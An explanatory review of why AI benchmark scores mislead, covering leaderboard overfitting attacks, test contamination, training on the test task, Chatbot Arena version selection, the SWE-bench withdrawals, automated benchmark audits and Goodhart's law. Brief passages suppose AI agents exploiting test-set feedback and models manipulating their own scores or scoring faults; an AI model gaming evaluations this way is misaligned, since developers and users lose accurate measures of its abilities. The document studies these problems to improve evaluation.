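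Publishing only the winner's name does not help in the worst case. An attacker can submit a model with an unknown score alongside one with a chosen score, see which wins, and narrow down the unknown score by repeating the comparison. Limiting the choice of weights does help, because if users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, the number of criteria has to be proportional to k, not log k, before the √k rule applies. But users who want to combine criteria then have no ranking to consult.

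Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four public leaderboards for language models. They divided each benchmark's questions into a reused part, which the attacker could get scores on, and a held-out part. For each benchmark they picked two real models with different strengths and built thousands of "routers", which randomly send each question to one of the two models. They scored the routers from archived answers, so they did not have to run any models. The attacker submitted 2,048 entries to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others. The last entry was a router that followed the majority vote of the earlier routers that had scored well.

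They compared two kinds of feedback. Under record-only feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it beat all earlier ones. Under per-task feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless some earlier entry was at least as good on all the tasks and better on at least one. The table shows the results of 250 trials. The gap is the largest difference, at any point in a trial, between the best overall score on display and the best score on the held-out questions. One trial in ten had a larger gap than the one shown. A false winner is a final router that beat all the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

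| Leaderboard | Gap, per-task feedback | Gap, record-only feedback | False winners, per-task feedback | False winners, record-only feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw scores for about 1,000 random routers under per-task feedback, but for only about two under record-only feedback.

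Record-only feedback still produced many false winners, probably because the luckiest of thousands of routers can lead a small test without any majority vote, and LiveBench had only 204 reused questions. Requiring a new record to beat the old one by more than half a point cut the false winners on HELM Capabilities to 8% under record-only feedback, but only to 67% under per-task feedback. Larger margins produced fewer false winners but could also hide real improvements.

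These results are compatible with those of Fregonara and colleagues, who studied an honest search through 30 random configurations. Allouah and Duchi designed their attack to exploit the leaderboard, and no ordinary developer submits thousands of random routers. However, many real leaderboards give out more information than the attacker received, because they publish every model's score on every task.

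### Thousands of attempts by agents

An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks on its own, can write a program, see how it scores and try again thousands of times. Even if it never cheats, it may use a test set very differently from how researchers did in the 2010s.

Some of the protection does not depend on who is submitting. The bound for tests with many classes applies to agents and people alike, but Feldman and colleagues showed that it weakens when the submitter starts from a good model, as agents can. The Ladder's guarantee also holds for any submitter, if the organisers run it on a single ranking. For several criteria, Allouah and Duchi offer a version that publishes a model's scores, with added noise, only if the model is clearly best under some weighting of the criteria. With many criteria, it too may need a very large test set.

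None of these studies measured what agents submit, so what follows is inference. An agent can log every score and consult the log before each attempt, so there is little reason to expect it to ignore small gains or forget old results, as people may. The number of attempts matters less than how the agent uses the scores. Testing even a million models fixed in advance would cause little overfitting, but an agent that studies its score on each task and combines its most successful attempts is closer to the router attack.

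Agents built on the same few language models may keep producing near-copies of one another's programs, which would preserve the protection that Mania and colleagues found. If agents try very different approaches, their submissions will agree less, and Mania and colleagues' bound will move back towards the ordinary one. Organisers could check this without new data by comparing which items each submission got right. If agreement falls well below the levels seen in image classification, they would have reason to publish fewer scores or collect more test items.

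## What goes wrong with benchmarks for language models?

Most of the evidence that reused tests still rank models correctly comes from contests such as ImageNet's, in which everyone trained their models on the same examples. Large language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions or write software, have no common training set. Each company assembles its own, largely from the web, and many do not disclose what it contains. The questions and answers of popular benchmarks are on the web too. Companies also have a commercial reason to want high scores, since they quote them when they launch a model and a high rank brings press attention.

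A language model's score can mislead for three different reasons:

- **Contamination** is the presence of test items, or close copies, in the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identification number of a software-repair task, recited details of the task and its official solution.
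- **Training on the test task** means using material that resembles the test without containing its items. The developers of the Chinese model family Qwen 1.5, for example, mixed instructions and answers into the text from which it first learned language.
- **Adaptive overfitting** needs no leak at all. A developer with several finished versions of a model may run them all on one benchmark and release the version with the highest score, part of which is luck on those questions. The router attack on multi-criteria leaderboards also worked from scores alone.

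Testing a model on new questions in the same style as the benchmark's can reveal contamination and adaptive overfitting, because memorised answers and luck do not carry over to new questions. This does not reveal training on the test task, since practice with exam questions also helps on new ones.

### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of about 8,500 word problems that require only basic arithmetic. By June 2024 the top models scored above 95% on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked these scores much as Recht and colleagues had checked ImageNet's. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people to write new problems in the same style without help from any language model. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer,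 and the team dropped the problem if the two answers differed. The resulting benchmark, GSM1k, contains the 1,205 of 2,108 problems that remained after these checks and a final step that matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's.

The team tested in several ways whether the new test was simply harder. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

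The worst model scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old test. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral scored lower on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. A score of 80% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the score on the old test also has an error, so a two-point drop in one model could be due to chance. The same drop across a whole family of models is better evidence of a real difference.

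On ImageNet, nearly all the models' scores fell together and the ranking held. Here only some scores fell, so a buyer who relied on GSM8K would have overrated those models relative to the others. But even the overrated models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell 6 points, yet it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size.

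Zhang, Da and colleagues tested whether contamination caused the drops by measuring the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions, since language models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the questions a higher probability did tend to drop further, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would be a perfect match). But Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra training in mathematics, was among the most overfitted even though it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet the models' scores hardly dropped. Some developers may have caused overfitting in other ways, by gathering training problems very similar to GSM8K's or by picking the version of their model that scored best on it.

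The strongest models may have avoided the drop because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because the models could solve the new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. A company would be unlikely to filter the data for only one of its models, so the team leaned towards the second explanation.

Deliberate contamination can do far more. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, trained small models directly on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a Stanford collection of ten tests. They used versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, older language models with fewer than 250 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In one experiment, each model trained on nine of the test sets and never saw the remaining one. The published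 comparison with the leaderboard uses BART:

| Test | Best model on the leaderboard, May 2025 | BART, 139 million parameters | BART, 23 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 80.9% | 87.0% | 82.8% |
| LegalBench (law) | 75.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 92.0% | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| OpenBookQA (unseen in training) | 97.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

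The larger of these models beat the leaders on all nine tests it had trained on. Random guessing would earn some marks on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, so a score of zero suggests that the models had not learned to answer in the right form. Anyone who used such a model for a minute would see that it was poor, but a large model that had memorised part of a test on top of its real abilities would be much harder to spot.

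Developers who want to avoid contamination compare their training data with the tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026) describes a thorough check. The developers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A search by meaning can catch paraphrases that a search for identical wording would miss. But the check covers only those 1,535 tasks, not the large part of the web that a language model has usually been trained on already.

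### Practising for the exam

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as chat assistants. The researchers divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the training text, or choosing the text by its effect on benchmark scores.

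Newer models might score higher simply because they are bigger or trained for longer. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θN

where C is the amount of computation spent on training, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c marks the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

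The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, so the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

They could also create the lead deliberately. When they gave a group of older models practice, it scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without practice. After further practice for both groups, the gap fell to 0.6 points.

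None of this excludes contamination, since practice might help a model catch up with one that had memorised the test. So the researchers changed the format of the questions. ARC, a science test, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally score a model by which of four answers it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, the lead almost disappeared when they switched to the continuation format. A model that had memorised the questions should have had an advantage in both formats, since the questions were the same, so the newer models were mostly just better at taking multiple-choice tests.

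Equal practice also changed how families of models compared. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 did better than Llama 2 for the same amount of computation, and Pythia, whose training text probably contained little exam material, did no better than guessing at any size. After practice, all three improved with computation at nearly the same rate, and none was clearly ahead. Progress since November 2023, measured by the best accuracy available for a given amount of computation, shrank to about a sixth of what it had been before practice.

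The lost 19 points reflect a real benefit to someone who uses a model as it comes, because that person benefits from whatever practice its developer provided, and a model that does arithmetic well is useful for arithmetic. But the points are misleading as evidence that the newer developers had found a better way to train models, which is how researchers usually interpret a benchmark result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider such practice cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or forbid it.

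### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, has no fixed questions to leak. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, a model with score A beats one with score B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes.

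Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these votes on 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some companies had been testing unreleased versions under false names and publishing only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Google had ten private versions in the first three months of 2025, and the researchers saw none from academic laboratories. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena.

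Picking the best of several versions raises a score even if all the versions are identical. Suppose a company submits k copies of one model, and each receives 3,000 votes against equally good opponents. Each copy's share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√3,000, or 0.91 percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point of wins is worth about 7 points of score, so the standard error of the score is about 6.3 points. The highest of k normally distributed scores lies, on average, a known number of standard deviations above the mean:

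| Identical copies | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 points |

Twelve or thirteen points correspond to winning about 52% of votes instead of 50%, a difference no visitor would notice, but they can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

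*The Leaderboard Illusion* claims larger gains than this, but its figures conflict. Its text puts the gain in a simulation at about 50 points for 20 versions, while a summary box gives about 100 points for ten. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation simply drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. It puts the real gain from selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It adds that this gain fades as new visitors vote on the published model, and that the 17-point difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error.

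The operators are right about luck. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, four times the chance error at 3,000 votes. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the simulation, makes the same argument. According to both the note and the operators, a leaderboard's job includes helping a company find its best version. But "best" means best at pleasing Arena voters, and new votes from the same kind of people will not remove an advantage gained by fitting their taste. In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about twice its standard error, so part of it is probably real.

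The competition is fair only if every provider has the same chance to select among its versions. The operators say that their rules have been public since March 2024, that any provider may submit as many versions as there is room for, and that they helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues say the policy was undisclosed and only some providers knew about it. They recommended publishing every score and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. The operators promised a smaller change. If a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, they will mark the published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

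A second complaint concerns the data that developers can collect from visitors' requests to their models in the Arena and use for training. The researchers estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable parameters had received 29.7% between them. The operators countered that open models make up 40.9% of the Arena, not 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about categories, because the paper counts fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from those whose developers release only the parameters. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%.

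When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena material in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This is training on the test task, and some companies receive far more Arena data than others. Arena's operators point out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI model, so the experiment does not measure the effect on votes by people. Scores on ArenaHard and Arena are closely correlated, according to the paper, but nobody has shown that an advantage gained this way carries over to Arena in full.

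### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

Software seems easier to test fairly, because one can run a program and see whether it works. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real bug reports and feature requests from 12 public Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must change the code. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

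On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same. Over the previous six months the best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need, such as a function with a particular name that the report never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

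The 59.4% is a share of the difficult tasks only. It equals 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. With scores that close to the limit, a further gain could easily come from inside knowledge. GPT-5.2, for example, had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only". The report does not mention this parameter, but the model's written reasoning mentioned it from later versions of the software.

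OpenAI then had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. GPT-5 could see the answers, so another model checked that its questions had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the report for some tasks. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model remembered, so the results establish that the contamination exists but not how much it raised any model's score. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

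As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks from Scale AI. The next day a writer on the forum LessWrong posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks done with Claude's help. The most common fault was tests that barely checked what the task asked for. In one case, the tests dated from before the project had fixed a bug in its "is not one of" operator, so a correct solution would fail.

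OpenAI reached a similar verdict. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and retracts its recommendation. The retraction came on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and experienced engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two.

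The best score on SWE-bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task rejected every correct solution, no model could have scored above 73% by the agents' count of broken tasks, or 66% by the engineers'. The leading model must have passed many of the broken tasks. Lenient tests explain some of this, but they were the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. To pass the other broken tasks, the model had to guess the unstated requirement, work it out from the surrounding code, or remember it.

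OpenAI did not name a successor this time. It called for new benchmarks with tasks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, instead of tasks taken from the records of old projects.

### How often are the questions wrong?

Two research groups in 2026 used AI models to look for such faults across many benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a program that gives a language model a task's instructions, official solution, scoring script and software environment, and asks it whether they are consistent. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review, BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's makers confirmed. In one task, the instructions specified a particular file of heart recordings, but the official solution used a different file. In another, the instructions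 required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, but the scoring script searched the answer for the drugs' ordinary names.

The team measured how much such a check misses on 50 biology tasks from BIXBench in which experts had independently found 24 faults. Five models together found 20 of them (83.3%), and the whole audit cost less than $15.

The larger survey is by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault, one that should make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them:

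| Field | Tasks | Share with a major fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |

Mathematics questions have clear answers, and most of the faults in mathematics benchmarks were unclear instructions. In safety and alignment benchmarks, about half of the faults were in the scoring, which often relies on another AI model as judge or on a list of criteria that does not cover every good answer.

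The auditor also makes mistakes, so these percentages are rough. Wang and colleagues tested a version that used a slightly older model on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose maintainers had independently proposed repairs for 21 faults. The auditor found 14 of them. Of the 24 faults it reported on those tasks, 58% matched the maintainers' list exactly and 71% matched at least partly. On ScienceAgentBench, only 41% matched exactly. Some of the unmatched reports were probably real faults that nobody had listed, but others must have been false alarms.

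When the researchers removed the tasks with reported faults, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The increase is unsurprising, since tasks that reject correct answers lower the average. More importantly, the ranking of the models also changed, probably because some models are better than others at guessing what a faulty test will accept.

### What the remedies cost

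Keeping the questions private, as the DARPA evaluations did, prevents contamination, but outsiders then have to trust the test's owner because they cannot check the questions for faults. The LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro was possible within a day because the tasks were public. Privacy is also incomplete, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers. The GSM1k team believed that companies do not normally train on such requests, but held back some spare problems in case the rest leaked. The team also promised to publish the whole set once three open models of different origins had reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. Such a promise lets outsiders check the questions, but only after most of the scores have served their purpose.

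A benchmark that regularly renews its questions can publish them as soon as each round ends. The easiest way to renew a test is to use a template that produces the same problem with different numbers, but as Zhang, Da and colleagues point out, templates cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. Writing new problems by hand takes a lot of work, and 43% of those written for GSM1k never made it into the test. Renewal also makes scores from different dates hard to compare, a difficulty CASP has with its new proteins. In Chatbot Arena, the questions change daily, and the scoring method has to connect old and new models through a chain of comparisons. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving votes, without any announcement. When models disappear while visitors' requests are changing, the remaining comparisons may no longer support a single ranking.

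Equal preparation is the only one of these remedies that deals with training on the test task. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried it on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training each model on a benchmark's practice set before testing it. They measured agreement between two benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without preparation, the average τ was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs of models. With preparation, it was 0.76, or agreement on 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The τ between the two mathematics tests rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

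Some of this agreement may come from the choice of benchmarks. The researchers left out six on which the training gave odd results, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. But the rise in agreement is large and nearly universal, which suggests that much of the disagreement between language-model benchmarks reflects what each model happened to be trained on.

Equal preparation might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats a benchmark as a game between developers who can each work to raise their scores. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, which means that some developer can always gain by changing strategy alone. If the organisers tune every model before testing, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which models rank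 by their underlying quality.

Giving models extra training before ranking them is difficult in practice. The study by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt required 1,464 trained models, each the best of three attempts, and included none above 14 billion parameters because it lacked the computing power. A benchmark must also supply at least 1,000 practice examples, which many newer ones do not have. The organisers must be able to train the models too, but the parameters of the most capable commercial models are secret, so these can be included only if the company offers a training service or does the work itself. A ranking by potential also does not tell a user how well a model works without the extra training.

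## When does a higher score stop meaning better work?

New test items can expose a score that comes from luck or leaked answers. They do not help if the test measures the wrong thing, because new items of the same kind will have the same flaw. Suppose a company ranks translation programs by how many of a professional translator's words each program also uses. A program that produced the right words in the wrong order would score as well on a million new sentences as on the first hundred, even if the professional's translations contained no mistakes.

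### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his remark that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished and named four ways this happens.

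Regressional Goodhart arises whenever the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Similarly, a company that releases the highest-scoring of many versions of a model will tend to get a good one whose score was also raised by luck or by an unusually good fit to that test.

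In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a score and the quality it is meant to measure holds over the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. A program whose ImageNet accuracy rises from 50% to 70% has almost certainly become better at recognising objects. But many of the images have several plausible labels, so near the top of the scale a program can also gain by guessing which one is official. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that one model's gains over another shrank when researchers scored the models against expert labels that allowed several answers per image.

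Causal Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies programs that score a language model's answers, gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a scoring program may learn to give long answers higher scores. If a benchmark used such a program as its judge, a developer could raise a model's score by making its answers longer without making them better.

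Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate gaming. Hasan and colleagues experimented with this by training tiny language models on public test sets, and these outscored the leading models. A model could also manipulate its own score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models of 2022 as too weak to do this, but calls it plausible that later ones would be able to.

*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest of these problems to handle, because one can calculate how much to discount a high score.

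### Choosing the best of 1,000

Suppose the true qualities of 1,000 candidate programs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each program's score is its quality plus an independent error from the same distribution. The two variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed values is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the top score at about 4.6. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any given score, and the winner's expected quality is only about 2.3.

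| Candidates | Average top score | Expected quality of the top scorer | Expected quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Choosing by score still works, since a program with a quality of 2.3 is better than about 99% of the candidates. But anyone who assumes the score equals the program's quality will expect twice the quality they get.

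A second test with new items will reveal this if the errors were luck with particular test items, because the winner's score will drop to about 2.3. If the errors came from something that always raises the score, such as a chatty style that the judges like, the winner will score about 4.6 again and its quality will seem confirmed.

Large errors can do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect, and selecting for higher scores still improves quality, as in the table. But if the errors follow a power law and have more extreme values than the goal, then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower quality. In the example above, suppose one of the 1,000 programs exploits a scoring fault worth 10 points. It will almost certainly come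 first, but its expected quality is 0, the same as for a program chosen at random.

### From one data set to a general claim

Psychologists have long had to ask whether an intelligence test measures intelligence. Their term for this is construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the idea to benchmarks. A benchmark score describes performance on one data set, and anyone who wants to conclude more from it has to add assumptions and defend them.

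Their main example is ImageNet, where the error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. To conclude that programs had become better at recognising images, one has to take three steps:

| Step | What one must assume | Evidence for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| From the test images to other images of the same kind | The models are independent of the test images, which are numerous and drawn independently from one source | Researchers reused the images for years, but rankings held on a rebuilt test set |
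| From ImageNet to other data sets | Results stay similar on other data and tasks, and results under one metric are informative about others | Rankings mostly hold; percentages do not |
| From data sets to image recognition in general | The task captures the essentials of recognising images, the pictures represent their classes, and the metric reflects success | Mixed |

The last step depends mostly on judgment. The organisers of the ImageNet contest added 90 dog breeds to make it harder, so a program can raise its score a good deal by learning to tell terriers apart. The contest also allowed five guesses per picture. A program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan for a picture of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks, although four of its guesses are absurd. Freiesleben and Zezulka, like Hardt, therefore trust ImageNet's rankings more than its accuracy figures.

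Low scores also need careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submissions predicted six outcomes for 15-year-olds, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off. These scores would show that nobody can predict how people's lives will turn out only if the survey had covered enough families and recorded everything relevant. It had three times as many variables as families. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found causes the survey had missed, such as a strong social network outside the immediate family that helped one child do better at school than predicted. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data people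 usually have will probably be poor.

### Code that passes the tests

The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified sometimes reject good repairs, but they can also accept repairs that the software's developers would not want. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how often this happens. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.

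METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and covered 95 of its 500 tasks. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told who or what had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

One maintainer may reject a change that another would accept. To allow for this, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

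Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not fix the reported problem.

The models had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the code after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks that better instructions could remove many of the faults, and does not claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work. But METR also made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers not to object to changes that lacked their own tests. The result is good evidence that a score of 60% does not mean a project can use 60% of what the model produces.

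METR's comparison of acceptance rates with benchmark scores is much weaker evidence about progress. Acceptance rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the standard error of this difference was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that led the field when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Right once or right every time

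Even when a benchmark has suitable tasks, the way it counts successes can hide differences that matter to users. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) compares how often a model gets an answer right with how often it does so consistently. It uses 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family is built around a question that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four attempts.

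The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family. Questions that depend on visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less on these than on questions about text and symbols.

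Repetition alone can cause a drop like this, without any new weakness in the model. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The stricter figure matters most to someone who wants to run a task thousands of times without supervision. Someone who checks every answer and can ask again may care more about whether at least one answer is right, and by that measure all five leaders scored 100%.

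The choice of measure matters more for weaker models. One solved almost 99% of the families when a single success was enough, barely behind the leaders, but only 18.6% when it had to succeed consistently. The leaders' consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The researchers kept only questions that some model had failed, so these percentages do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

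### Adding what the models get wrong

Choosing questions that current models fail also keeps a benchmark from becoming too easy. In a dynamic benchmark, developers train a model on the current data, people search for examples it gets wrong, the organisers add these examples to the data, and the cycle repeats.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, calculate how far this process can go. They make generous assumptions: the labels are correct, people can find all the latest model's mistakes, and developers can always get the error rate down to a small share ε of whatever data they train on. With ε at 1%, three rounds work like this:

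1. Model 1 is wrong on 1% of ordinary examples.
2. Model 2 trains on a mixture, half ordinary examples and half Model 1's mistakes, and is wrong on 1% of it. Even if all its errors fall in the second half, it repeats only 2% of Model 1's mistakes. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 0.02% of ordinary examples.
3. Model 3 trains on equal parts of ordinary examples, Model 1's mistakes and Model 2's mistakes, so it also repeats few of them.
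4. A majority vote of the three models is wrong only where at least two of them are, which is at most 0.08% of ordinary examples.

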